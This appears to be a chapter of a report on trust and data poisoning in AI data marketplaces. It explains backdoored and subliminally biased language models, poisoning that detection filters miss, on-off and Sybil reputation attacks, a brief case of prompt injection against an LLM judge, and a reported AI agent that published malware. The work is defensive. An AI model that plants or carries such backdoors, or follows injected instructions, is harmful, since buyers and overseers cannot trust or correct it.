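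Sellers who don't get paid may leave. Song and colleagues ran the same ten sellers through five tasks in a row, assuming that honest sellers quit after a set number of consecutive unpaid rounds and attackers always stay. Under MartFL, attackers made up 100 percent of the remaining sellers when honest sellers quit after two unpaid rounds, 95 percent when they quit after three, and 39 percent when they quit after five. In the five-round case, five of the seven honest sellers remained. FLTrust lost almost no honest sellers, because it accepted nearly everyone.

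These results might be less bad if they didn't assume that attackers never quit, though an attacker who wants to plant a backdoor has reason to tolerate some unpaid work. More broadly, an update can fail a check because it is harmful or because it is unusual. An operator could record these two kinds of failure separately and lower a supplier's score only for confirmed harm.

### Data that looks harmless

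Some poison is hard for even a careful inspector to recognize. An inspector can see a wrong label on a picture, but a clean-label attack leaves the label correct and changes the picture slightly. For example, a supplier could alter a few correctly labeled photos of speed limit signs so that a model represents them internally much as it represents one particular stop sign. The photos still look like speed limit signs to a person, but a model trained on them may misread that stop sign as a speed limit sign.

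Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite a study in which 48 professional annotators inspected images from 16 attacks and missed more than 86 percent of the poisoned images that were altered but correctly labeled. If the poisoned images in our delivery were of this kind, an inspector who recognized 14 percent of them and looked at 100 images from the delivery would have about a 30 percent chance of finding any.

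Many automatic detectors compare new data with a reference set that the operator believes to be clean. Building this set from deliveries by the highest-rated suppliers would be risky, because a trusted supplier who poisoned it could protect later poisoned deliveries from detection. Han and colleagues report that five such detectors failed when less than 1 percent of the reference set was poisoned. One of them performed worse than random guessing with a single poisoned image among 100.

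Subliminal learning goes further, because an inspector reading the training data would see no trace of what the model learns from it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment, which Cloud and colleagues published in 2025. They instructed a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a "student" copy of the same model on the rest. When asked for its favorite animal, the student often answered "cat."

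The effect was fragile in Nief and colleagues' experiments. It occurred with LoRA, a common method that saves computation by training a small add-on instead of all the model's weights, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also usually required the same opening instructions in training and testing. In one setting, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of answers under the instructions used in training, but in 12.9 percent with no instructions. Even an attacker may struggle to predict the result. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), 60 of 102 teachers showed a preference above 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet their students' preferences ranged from 0.036 to 0.968.

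The original method also failed when the teacher and student came from different model families. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) overcame that limit by using ordinary questions and short answers instead of numbers. In one example, a teacher from Google's Gemma family wrote the answers with a hidden bias in favor of the United Kingdom, and filters removed anything that referred to the country. After fine-tuning on what remained, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 named the United Kingdom in about half of its answers to questions about its favorites, while models trained on comparable clean data almost never did.

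The researchers then tested filters against this data. A judge model that knew the target and exactly how the attack worked flagged only 5.8 percent of the pro-UK examples, and no other filter in the main tests flagged more. The ordinary filters generally flagged poisoned examples about as often as clean ones. After the informed judge removed the examples it flagged, GPT-4.1 named the United Kingdom 56 percent of the time. Having another model reword every answer lowered the figure only to 44 percent. The same types of filter caught every example of a standard backdoor with an odd trigger word, so they are still worth running.

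Our supplier probably couldn't carry out this attack through a large shared dataset. In most of the experiments, every training example was poisoned, and success depended on the poisoned share rather than the number of examples, so a supplier with 1 percent of the data would have little effect. A buyer who fine-tunes a model on one supplier's delivery alone is much more vulnerable to it.

Ratings can also carry hidden traits. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained a student model only on its own answers, scored by a judge model with a hidden trait, and the student picked up the trait through the scores. A firm that sells only ratings could therefore pass on a bias without supplying any text to inspect.

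### Poison that works only after mixing

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's advice to quarantine and test outside data assumes that a delivery has the same effect on a model alone as it does in the buyer's full dataset. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases where it doesn't. They told a teacher model to respond only in German and had it continue number lists for a user called Michael. A student model fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. A student fine-tuned on those lists plus 100,000 clean ones written for other users answered in German 72 percent of the time when the prompt contained the name Michael, and never otherwise.

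Longer training doesn't explain the difference. The researchers trained another student on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps, and it produced no German. Training on twenty times as many poisoned lists, again with no clean ones, produced at most 4 percent German.

Their explanation is that the name Michael and the number task always appear together in the poisoned lists, so either could be linked to German, and training mostly links it to the task. That link has no effect on the test questions, which are ordinary conversation. Clean lists contain the same task without German, so training links German to the name instead, and the name then works as a trigger in any conversation.

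The effect also appears outside subliminal learning and LoRA. The researchers trained all the weights of a small image classifier on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 that had a white patch in the corner and the false label 7. When tested on other digits with the patch, the classifier labeled 9.8 percent of them as 7. Mixing 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4 into the training data raised that to 60.5 percent. An inspector would easily spot the false labels, but testing a model trained only on the poisoned images might not reveal the backdoor.

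The clean data strengthened the poison most when it had the same format and task as the poison. A marketplace creates this condition when it combines one kind of data from many suppliers. An operator who trains a test model on each delivery should therefore mix in similar data from other suppliers first. Even then, the test model will answer normally until someone mentions Michael, so the operator still needs a way to find an unknown trigger.

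### The best current checks

Detection has improved considerably for attacks that leave a consistent pattern. Han and colleagues' method, SAGE, starts with a few examples that an expert has confirmed as clean or poisoned and flags other images that resemble the poisoned ones. Against three clean-label attacks on a standard image set, SAGE found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images while discarding less than 2 percent of the training data. The attacks then succeeded at most 5 percent of the time. Because SAGE needs known poisoned examples, it is best suited to cleaning up after someone has already found some of the poison.

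Other methods examine the trained model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a Microsoft scanner caught 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and flagged none of 13 clean models. The scanner tries to reconstruct the trigger without advance knowledge of it or the hidden behavior. It was less reliable when the hidden behavior was writing insecure code, which varies from one answer to the next. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. By the same calculation as for 50 clean deliveries, the true rate could be as high as 21 percent.

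Scanning a model's weights may even reveal a trigger without the model being run. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a scan that identified part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors. Both models were small, one with 360 million parameters. In eight models whose training penalized the telltale pattern, the trigger no longer ranked first overall, although it still did at some individual places in the weights. An attacker who knows about the scan can therefore make it less reliable.

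Low doses of poison are also harder to detect. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) gave a language model one-page summaries of how fine-tuning had changed a model's weights. In five of its seven misses, only 4 percent of the training data was poisoned and the summary contained just one or two telling lines.

Some attacks have no trigger word and affect a whole type of task, such as inserting a brand name into every summary. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) looks for these attacks by comparing a model before and after fine-tuning. The method runs both versions on 141 kinds of task, picks the three on which their predictions differ most, and samples answers. It then searches for words or phrases that appear in at least 60 percent of the fine-tuned model's answers and in none of the original's. In tests on 216 poisoned models, the researchers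 report few false alarms and that detection closely tracked the strength of the attack. An attacker could stay below the threshold by accepting a weaker effect, and the method works only if the target task is on the auditor's list.

Comparing a model before and after training can also reveal some subliminal traits. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) recovered implanted preferences from changes in the model's internal activity, and *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identified traits from weight changes without access to the training data. Asking the model direct questions can work too. In Draganov and colleagues' tests, this raised suspicion in 100 percent of evaluations of models with the hidden bias, compared with 30 percent for an unpoisoned model, but it did much worse when the bias appeared only after a trigger.

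When few suppliers are dishonest, most of the suppliers flagged by even a good scanner will be honest. Suppose that 100 suppliers each deliver one model, one of the models has a backdoor, and a scanner catches 88 percent of backdoors and wrongly flags 5 percent of clean models. It will flag about five honest suppliers on average, and only about 15 percent of its flags will be correct. An operator who suspended every flagged supplier would mostly punish honest ones.

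A reconstructed trigger helps with this problem because other people can test it. If typing a certain phrase makes the model issue a harmful command, the supplier and the buyers can confirm that, but they can't test an anomaly score in the same way. The operator can treat a flag as a reason to investigate, suspend the supplier only if the trigger works, and record the trigger in the log with the verdict. The operator can also keep old deliveries and scan them again when better methods appear, since a delivery may have passed in 2025 only because nobody could yet detect the poison in it.

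## Building a clean record and then attacking

Rescanning old deliveries can expose an attack after it has happened, but a supplier with a good record can wait for the most profitable moment to attack. It may also make money while building that record. At a profit of $200 per delivery, the supplier in the running example earned $10,000 from its 50 clean deliveries before it poisoned the 51st.

### Choosing the moment

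In the simplest plan, a supplier behaves honestly until an attack is worth more than its remaining business, then attacks once and leaves. It loses nothing from a ban, because it didn't intend to make another delivery.

A supplier that wants to stay in the marketplace can use an on-off attack, in which it makes $n$ good deliveries, then $m$ bad ones, and repeats the cycle. *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which a participant trains honestly until it has gained trust, trains on wrong labels for a while, and then behaves well again to repair its reputation.

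The length of the cycle depends on how the operator computes the score. Take the beta score with a forgetting factor of 0.9, so that the counts of good and bad deliveries both shrink by 10 percent each time, and an admission threshold of 0.90. After a long clean run, the good count is close to its limit of 10 and the score is 11/12, or 0.917. If the operator catches an attack, the good count falls to 9, the bad count rises to 1, and the score drops to 10/12, or 0.833. After $k$ more clean deliveries, the supplier qualifies again once

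$$\frac{11-0.9^{k}}{12}\ge 0.90.$$

That requires $0.9^k$ to be at most 0.2, which takes 16 clean deliveries. Because a trace of the old offense remains in the score, each later attack requires 17 clean deliveries, but that number never rises further. Even if the operator catches every attack, the supplier can poison one delivery in 18 forever, as long as it can make the clean ones somewhere while it is suspended. If the operator catches only 12 percent of attacks, a supplier that poisons every delivery will get away with about seven, on average, before the operator catches one.

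A supplier can also send clean data in small deliveries and attack in a large one. Weighting the score by delivery size makes this harder, because the supplier must deliver clean data in bulk before it qualifies.

### When an attack pays

Suppose an attack brings the supplier a gain $G$, and the operator catches it with probability $p$. A supplier that gets caught loses its future business, worth $V$, and its bond $B$, the money it deposited and forfeits for misconduct. On average the attack loses money if

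$$p(V+B) > G.$$

To estimate $V$, suppose the supplier earns $200 per delivery and has a discount factor of 0.95, meaning that it values profit from the next delivery at 95 percent of the same profit today. Its future business is then worth

$$V = 200\,(0.95+0.95^2+\cdots) = \frac{200\times 0.95}{0.05} = 3{,}800.$$

If the attack is worth $10,000, exclusion alone can't deter it, even if the operator catches every attack, because the supplier would lose only $3,800. The bond has to make up the difference. A 100-document spot check had a detection probability of 0.92 when the inspector recognized every poisoned document, and at that probability the bond must exceed about $7,100. When the inspector recognized only one in twenty, the probability was 0.12, which requires a bond of more than about $79,500.

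This calculation assumes that the attacker keeps its gain even if caught, as it would if the operator found the poison only after a buyer had deployed the model. If the operator checks the data before anyone trains on it, a detected attack earns nothing, and the condition becomes $p(V+B) > (1-p)G$. With the good inspector, the operator needs no bond, because the attacker's expected loss of about $3,500 exceeds its expected gain of $800. With the poor inspector, the bond still has to exceed about $69,500.

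Large bonds can make honest suppliers lose money. A supplier that earns $200 per delivery loses money on average if the operator wrongly seizes a $7,100 bond after more than 2.8 percent of deliveries, or a $79,500 bond after more than 0.25 percent. If the discount factor reflects what the supplier could earn with its money elsewhere, tying up $7,100 in a bond that pays no interest also costs it $355 per delivery, more than its $200 profit. The operator would have to pay interest on the bond and seize it only for confirmed poisoning.

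An ordinary bond won't deter a saboteur whose reward comes from outside the marketplace. If a backdoor in the bank's assistant is worth $1 million to a criminal group, the bond has to exceed about $1.08 million to deter the group, even with the good inspector. Honest suppliers with $3,800 of future business won't deposit that much. The marketplace can't set bonds higher than those suppliers can afford, but an attacker's potential gain has no comparable limit.

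A supplier also has no future sales to protect when it knows that a delivery is its last, so $V$ is zero and only the bond deters an attack. This is normal for the failed startups that sell their archives once. If buyers know that the 51st delivery is the last, they expect an attack on it and refuse to buy it. The 50th then becomes the last delivery that matters, so the supplier has no future sales to protect there either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier delivery. A relationship with no fixed end avoids this chain of reasoning, but a supplier may still know privately that it is about to leave.

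### Why reputations wear out

In 1982, the economists Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson showed how good conduct can last for a time in a relationship with a known end when one party is unsure what kind of person the other is. If buyers think a supplier might be honest by nature, a supplier who cares only about profit can gain by imitating an honest one, at least until the end is near. Fudenberg and Levine later showed that in a relationship without a fixed end, a party that is patient enough can expect to earn nearly as much as if it could commit to good conduct.

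Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, proved that such a reputation can't last forever if buyers observe conduct imperfectly. In their model, one long-lived party deals with a series of short-lived ones, which in a marketplace would be a supplier and its buyers. The supplier is either committed, and always careful, or strategic, and careful only when that is more profitable. After each sale, everyone sees a signal that is more often good when the supplier was careful, but either kind of conduct can produce either signal. In their example, the supplier earns 2 from a trusting buyer by being careful and 3 by being careless. A buyer who expects carelessness takes precautions, and a careless supplier then earns only 1.

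A strategic supplier with an excellent reputation can cheat occasionally because one failed check barely damages that reputation. Suppose careful deliveries pass 95 percent of checks and careless ones pass 80 percent. After one failed check, a buyer who was 50 percent sure that a supplier is careful will be only 20 percent sure, while a buyer who was 99 percent sure will still be 96 percent sure. But if the supplier keeps cheating, the failures accumulate and the reputation wears out. Cripps and colleagues proved that buyers almost surely learn the truth about the supplier in the end.

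The result assumes that buyers see only ambiguous evidence of a supplier's conduct. If they could observe conduct perfectly, a single lapse would expose a strategic supplier, and the fear of exposure could keep it honest permanently. A backdoor trigger that anyone can test is fairly close to perfect evidence, but only after someone has found it.

The theory also gives an operator a reason to weight old good deliveries less over time. Cripps and colleagues suggest that lasting reputations need a continuing source of uncertainty about the supplier, for instance because its character can change, as a company's might with new owners or staff. If the operator never becomes completely sure of a supplier, the supplier's latest delivery continues to matter.

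In a marketplace, though, a lapse can do more harm than it does in the model. An occasional careless delivery does one buyer a little harm, but a supplier that plants a backdoor may need only one lapse. Even if buyers eventually learn the truth about that supplier, they may learn it too late.

### Cheaters in a simulated market

In *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, Kerr and Cohen (2009) tested whether sellers profit from timing their attacks. They simulated 1,000 days of trading among 100 buyers and three groups of 250 sellers. One group was honest, another cheated at random half the time, and the third cheated according to a plan. A cheating seller took the money and sent nothing. Buyers found out 14 days after the purchase and, in systems that used shared reports, always reported it truthfully.

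In one plan, the sellers were honest for 45 days, cheated for 15 (roughly the time before complaints would reach other buyers), and then reopened under new names. In another, they delivered small orders and cheated on large ones, keeping enough honest sales to look respectable. The table shows a cheating seller's average profit over the second half of each simulation as a percentage of an honest seller's, so a figure above 100 means that cheating was more profitable.

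| Trust system | Random cheating | Honest for 45 days, then cheating for 15 | Honest on small orders, cheating on large ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and Cohen (buyer's own experience only) | 121.9% | 138.7% | 146.3% |
| Beta score | 62.9% | 59.2% | 126.2% |
| TRAVOS (own experience first, then others' reports) | 57.6% | 73.8% | 225.1% |
| Yu and Singh (own experience first, then referrals) | 82.4% | 269.7% | 199.9% |
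| Basic Trunits (trust units held in escrow) | 0.0% | 101.2% | 35.3% |

Random cheating, the usual test for such systems, was profitable against only one of the five, while cheating on large orders was profitable against four. The beta score withstood the 45-day plan because, by the time the cheaters came back, buyers had already identified reliable sellers and preferred them to strangers. TRAVOS did badly when sellers cheated only on large orders, apparently because buyers with enough experience of a seller ignored other people's warnings.

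Unlike the others, Basic Trunits requires a seller to set aside trust units for each sale, in proportion to the price. The seller gets them back with extra units if it delivers, and loses them if it cheats. The same units can't cover two sales at once, so a seller can't cheat on hundreds of orders before the first complaint arrives. The 45-day plan still broke even, mainly because new accounts received free units. Kerr and Cohen note that a seller with steady sales accumulates more units than it needs and can use the surplus to cheat.

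The attack settings in the simulation were guesses and weren't tuned, so a determined cheater could probably do better. On the other hand, a third of the sellers followed an attack plan, which is a high share for most markets. The biggest difference from a data marketplace favors the defense. Every cheated buyer in the simulation found out within two weeks, while someone who buys a backdoored dataset may never find out.

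### More than two years of useful work on XZ Utils

The best-documented attack of this kind targeted XZ Utils, a free compression program that many versions of Linux include. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs how someone using the name Jia Tan sent a harmless first patch on October 29, 2021, and kept contributing useful work. Lasse Collin, who maintained the program as an unpaid hobby, had little time for it, and other accounts, probably fake, pressed him to share control.

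By December 30, 2022, after 14 months, Jia Tan could change the program's code directly. In March 2023 they published their first release and arranged for Google's automatic bug-finding service to send its reports to them. In January 2024 they moved the project's website to GitHub Pages, a hosting service, giving them control of the site. Their good conduct had gained them the means to publish an attack and some control over how other people would hear about problems.

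Jia Tan added the backdoor on February 23, 2024, almost 28 months after their first patch, and released it the next day. They hid most of it in files that looked like test data. The script that activated it was only in the packaged releases, so a reviewer who read only the public source code would have missed it (Freund, 2024, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*). On certain Linux systems, the backdoor would have let the attacker run commands without logging in.

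Andres Freund, who says he isn't a security researcher, found the backdoor through its side effects, not by reviewing Jia Tan's record. He noticed that remote logins were using too much processing power, with failed logins taking about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3, and that a memory-checking tool was reporting errors. He traced the delay to XZ and published his findings on March 29, 34 days after the release. By then the backdoor had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora. According to LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure*, it had also reached openSUSE Tumbleweed, and Freund probably caught it before anyone used it.

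Jia Tan would have met a requirement for a year or two of good work. Most of that work seems to have been legitimate, so better checks on the early patches wouldn't have helped much either.

### Fifteen clean versions of postmark-mcp in two days

A much quicker attack used postmark-mcp, a package that let AI assistants send email through the Postmark service. Its publisher put it on npm, a public registry of software packages. The security firm Koi reports that versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked properly. Version 1.0.16 added one line that secretly copied every outgoing email to an address on the publisher's site.

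Koi says such a tool can be legitimate "for months" before it turns, but this one had hardly any history. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) dates the first version to September 15, 2025, and ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates version 1.0.16 to September 17. The publisher therefore produced 15 clean versions in about two days. These versions took little work because, according to Koi, the publisher had copied the code from Postmark's public project. Postmark says it was not involved and that the publisher was impersonating it.

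If an operator had counted each version as a good delivery, the package would have had a beta score of 16/17, or 0.941, after two days. That passes a threshold of 0.90 and falls just short of 0.95. An operator should therefore require a minimum period of good conduct as well as a minimum number of deliveries.

Koi describes the publisher as a developer who used a real name and had a page of legitimate projects, and Snyk found 31 other npm packages under the same account. This reputation gave the package access to its users' email, including any passwords and invoices they sent. Koi's estimate that about 300 organizations were using it rests on a guess that a fifth of some 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use. ThaiCERT counted just over 1,643 downloads in total.

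Koi says its software flagged the change in behavior when version 1.0.16 appeared. Koi sells that software, so it has an interest in making the claim, but the method suits the problem well because it compares a new version with earlier ones and ignores the publisher's reputation. By September 25 the package was gone from npm, but installed copies kept working.

Both attacks used software rather than training data. Freund could measure a slow login, and Koi could identify the added line of code. A backdoored dataset may show neither sign, so an operator may take longer to discover it.

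The closest case involving AI models in 2026 also used ordinary malware. A Hugging Face account uploaded two models on November 22 and 24, according to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026). Each file contained a hidden Windows program that did nothing at first. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that an update on November 26 made the models start every reply with a command that would unpack and run the program. By the next day, people had downloaded the two models 1,946 times. A security researcher found them by scanning every public model on the site.

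That account waited only a few days, and its files contained malware from the start, so it never had a clean record. An attacker hardly needs one on an open repository. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes another account, with no history, that published a malicious model the same week. Attackers have more reason to spend months building a record where the operator requires one.

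### Longer memory and harsher penalties

Operators can respond to on-off attacks by remembering more of a supplier's past. Wu and Konstantinidis found that current reputation systems lack complete, trustworthy long-term tracking of data exchanges. But a long memory can help the attacker if the operator remembers good and bad deliveries equally well. With no forgetting and a threshold of 0.90, the operator could catch our supplier four times after its 50 clean deliveries and still not exclude it. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, the operator would exclude the supplier after the first detected attack.

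The operator could instead penalize bad deliveries more heavily. In the 16-delivery example, counting the attack five times raises the number of clean deliveries needed for readmission to 30. The increase is modest because the larger penalty also fades by 10 percent per delivery. Making bad marks fade more slowly has a bigger effect. If good marks still fade by 10 percent and bad ones by only 1 percent, readmission takes 150 clean deliveries, or almost three years at one a week.

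This rule also hurts honest suppliers if the checks raise false alarms. When all marks fade at 10 percent, an honest supplier stays above the threshold on average as long as the checks wrongly fail no more than 2 percent of its deliveries. When bad marks fade at 1 percent, that limit drops to about 0.22 percent. False alarms can be far more common than that, so an operator should reserve slow fading for confirmed poisoning.

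Salehi-Abari and White (2010) proved more generally that, against four well-known types of trust model, a cheater can always find a cycle of good and bad conduct that works indefinitely. Against another model, AER, no single fixed cycle works forever, because the cheater needs more good acts to regain the same level of trust each time. An operator could copy this by doubling the required number of clean deliveries after every confirmed offense. Five successive offenses would then require 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256 deliveries. But the rule does nothing about the first attack, so it has no effect on a supplier that plans only one.

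Two recent studies of federated learning take opposite approaches to participants whose conduct varies. One of them, *FLARE* (Younesi, Kiss and colleagues, 2025), uses each participant's history. Its reputation score combines how consistently the participant performs, how unusual its updates look and how its behavior changes over time. Participants with lower scores get less influence, and the least trusted are excluded. The threshold for exclusion becomes stricter after recent attacks. In tests with 100 participants, *FLARE* reports up to 16 percent better robustness than existing defenses. One attack added a persistent drift to honest updates that was too small to notice in any single round, but a record of many rounds can help expose it.

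Younesi and colleagues also argue that filters that keep no record of past behavior are vulnerable to participants who behave well at first. That seems only partly right. Such a filter can't detect a slow drift, but an attacker also can't build up credit with it by behaving well. In Bouchiha and Blanc's experiment, waiting 60 rounds before attacking barely changed the detection rate.

*EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) evaluates updates afresh in every round. In the attacks studied, each attacker chooses every round whether to send a poisoned update or an honest one that might earn trust, so some rounds contain no poison and others a great deal. The server groups similar updates and uses a few participants known to be honest to identify which group to keep. The paper reports better results than existing defenses on two image datasets and a news dataset, whether attackers were few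 or many.

A clean record doesn't help an attacker under this method unless the operator uses it to choose the reference participants, who are treated as known to be honest. A patient attacker would then try to become one of them. Both studies concentrate on attacks that make a model worse, so they don't show how well either method would catch a patient supplier who plants a backdoor.

### Delayed payment and gradual access

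If bonds are too expensive, an operator can hold back a supplier's earnings instead. Suppose each delivery sells for $1,000 and costs $800 to produce. Withholding payment for the latest eight deliveries gives the operator $8,000 to seize, enough to replace the $7,100 bond. Replacing the $79,500 bond would mean withholding payment for 80 deliveries, and an honest supplier would have to spend $64,000 on production before receiving anything. The operator must also hold the money for longer than it takes to discover an attack. If poisoned data typically stays hidden for a year, a 60-day delay won't recover much.

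At least one operating marketplace uses a bond, though it doesn't delay payment. Agoragentic, where AI agents buy services from one another, seizes a seller's bond if it suspends the seller's listings for breaking its rules, according to its *Security & Transparency*. Its sample log shows payments settling in the same second as the service. Sellers can also earn verification levels. The middle level requires an 80 percent success rate over at least ten uses, a manual test and confirmation of identity. The top level requires a 95 percent success rate over 30 days and a full security review. An attacker as patient as Jia Tan would easily meet both track-record requirements, so the protection depends mostly on the security review.

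Buyers can also wait before using a delivery. Someone who waited 60 days before installing any new release would have avoided both the XZ backdoor and the malicious version of postmark-mcp. But waiting works only if someone else uses the product in the meantime and notices the problem, as Freund did on a test version of Debian. Poisoned data that sits unused for 60 days is just as dangerous afterward, unless the operator runs new checks on it.

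Gradual access limits what a supplier can do while its record is short. Suppose a newcomer may deliver 100 documents at first, and the limit rises by 10 percent after each clean delivery. The newcomer would need 49 clean deliveries to reach the full 10,000. An attacker who starts poisoning with the first delivery, and keeps poisoned documents to 2.5 percent of each delivery, would have to poison 26 deliveries in a row to place 250 of them in one buyer's training set. Even the inspector who recognizes only one poisoned document in twenty would have about a 96 percent chance of catching at least one of those deliveries, if the misses are independent.

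A patient attacker avoids those extra checks by submitting only clean data in all 49 deliveries. It can then hide all 250 poisoned documents in the next delivery, and the same inspector has only a 12 percent chance of noticing them. The attacker can also shorten the wait by building up several accounts at once.

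## Getting a good record without earning it

An attacker who builds up several accounts still has to do honest work under each name, but there are ways to get a good record without that work. A marketplace attaches a track record to a name or a key, and whoever controls it can change. A supplier can invent customers to praise it, abandon a name with a bad record, or take over a name that someone else has made trustworthy.

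### Ten suppliers who are really one

A Sybil attack makes detection less costly for the attacker. Suppose an inspector reads 100 documents from every 10,000-document delivery and recognizes any poisoned one. An attacker who hides 250 poisoned documents in a single delivery has an 8 percent chance of getting them through. If it has ten accounts and puts 50 poisoned documents in a delivery from each, every delivery passes with probability $0.995^{100}\approx 0.61$. Five deliveries are enough to place 250 documents, and the chance that at least five pass is

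$$\sum_{j=5}^{10}\binom{10}{j}\,0.61^{\,j}\,0.39^{\,10-j}\approx 0.84.$$

The attacker loses one account and 50 documents with each detection, while the other accounts keep selling. Splitting sales across accounts helps the attacker most when the checks are good. If an inspector recognizes only one poisoned document in twenty, a single delivery already gets through 88 percent of the time.

A separate bond for each account makes this plan expensive. The attacker can expect to lose about four of the ten bonds, or about $28,000 at $7,100 each, compared with an average of about $6,500 for the single delivery. That would deter someone hoping to make $10,000, but not $1 million.

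All the poisoned documents need the same trigger, so an inspector who finds one poisoned document and works out its trigger can also search the other deliveries for it. The operator should therefore finish sampling all the deliveries before releasing any. The search works well when the trigger is a rare string of characters, but a trigger that looks like an ordinary phrase will also turn up in clean documents.

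Attackers already spread their work over several accounts. HEAL Security's *Hackers Leveraged Hugging Face and ClawHub With 575+ Malicious Skills* reports a campaign on ClawHub, which distributes add-ons called "skills" for AI agents. The security company Acronis found 575 malicious skills under 13 developer accounts, and two attackers appeared to be behind most of the skills. Closing one account would have removed an average of 44 skills.

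### Fake praise and fake complaints

When suppliers' scores depend on ratings, fake accounts can also supply the ratings. If each of ten accounts gives every other account two good ratings, each has 18 good ratings and a beta score of 0.95. All ten would then meet the strict admission threshold from earlier without having delivered anything. Attacking a rival takes even less effort, since two bad ratings would lower a supplier with 50 good ones to 0.944 and exclude it.

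Jøsang and Ismail's discount for unknown raters stops a ring made entirely of new accounts, because their ratings carry no weight. But once one member has earned a real record, that member can vouch for the others. EigenTrust's basic calculation has a similar weakness, since ring members can pass all the trust they receive to one another.

When honest raters are too generous, fake praise can be harder to spot. On the auction site eBay, buyers and sellers rated each other, and some apparently withheld complaints for fear of getting one in return. One buyer told researchers that after a sale went wrong, the seller sent a check for more than the purchase price and asked the buyer not to leave a negative comment. Friedman and Resnick (2001) report both examples in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*.

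In May 2026, a Hugging Face account called Open-OSS copied the description of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model almost word for word and added a program that stole passwords from Windows computers. The copy became the site's top trending repository, with 667 likes and about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), these numbers were almost certainly inflated. Of the accounts that liked it, 657 had names that followed one of two automatic patterns, such as a first name, a last name and three digits.

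Some of the fake accounts also led HiddenLayer, a security firm, to another account they followed, which had six more repositories with nearly the same malicious program. An operator can look for rings by tracing such links, because fake accounts often have many links to one another and few to anyone else. But a ring of three or four is much harder to find than a large, dense group, and an attacker can easily choose less regular names.

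A stronger defense is to count a rating only after a paid transaction. Almost none of the ratings that Xiong and colleagues examined came with proof of payment. An attacker can still buy from itself, but it has to pay the marketplace's commission. At a 10 percent commission, 18 fake sales of $1,000 each cost $1,800 per account. Eighteen real sales at a profit of $200 each would earn $3,600, so the attacker fakes sales mainly to save time. The operator must also weight ratings by the value of the sale, or the attacker will use $1 transactions.

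Halborn, a blockchain security firm, suggests that anyone who vouches for an AI agent should deposit money in proportion to the score they vouch for, so that they lose money if someone discovers the recommendation was false. Halborn also warns of attacks on the record itself. Some reputation services use language models to judge agents' work, and an attacker may be able to plant instructions in the task logs that make the model rate a harmful action as a good one.

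### Starting again under a new name

Whitewashing limits how severely an operator can punish suppliers, because a supplier will abandon its name as soon as keeping it is worse than being new. With a forgetting factor of 0.9 and a threshold of 0.90, a newcomer qualifies after 16 clean deliveries. If banned suppliers can register again, they never have to wait longer than that, even if the operator doubles the penalty after each offense or lets bad marks fade slowly.

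A supplier whose record survives a name change can still escape it by opening a new account. In 2001, eBay let users rename their accounts and keep their feedback, but a user with a new email address could register from scratch. In the November 2026 case in which an AI agent published malware on Hugging Face, the account came back under a new name five hours after its first malicious model. ThreatRoundup reports that the site showed no warning for the second model. The account's internal ID number hadn't changed, so a record attached to that number would have stayed with the account. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day.

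Friedman and Resnick studied what happens when people can get new names for free. In their model, players meet in random pairs each period and either cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators get 1 each, and two cheats get 0 each. If only one player cheats, the cheat gets 2 and the other loses 1. A share $\alpha$ of the players leaves after each period, and newcomers take their places. Everyone can see the full history of every name, but nobody can tell a real newcomer from a cheat who has just changed names.

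If names were permanent, players could punish anyone who cheated in the previous period by cheating them in return, and nearly everyone would cooperate. When players can change names freely, a cheater can avoid this punishment by taking a new name. The players could instead agree to stop cooperating as soon as anybody cheats, but then one mistake or one malicious player would end cooperation for everyone.

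A sturdier arrangement makes newcomers pay dues. Established players cheat newcomers some of the time, and newcomers cooperate anyway in order to become established. A player who cheats gains 1 immediately. With probability $1-\alpha$ it is still playing in the next period, when it returns as a newcomer. If dues are payable in that period, being a newcomer costs it $2-\alpha$ on average. To cancel the gain, established players must therefore collect dues with probability

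$$q=\frac{1}{(1-\alpha)(2-\alpha)},$$

leaving out small corrections for mistakes and the number of players. With $\alpha=0.1$, that is about 58 percent of periods, and the average payoff falls from 1 to $1-\alpha/(2-\alpha)\approx 0.947$. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population with occasional mistakes, no other stable arrangement does significantly better. As long as new names are free, somebody has to treat honest newcomers badly.

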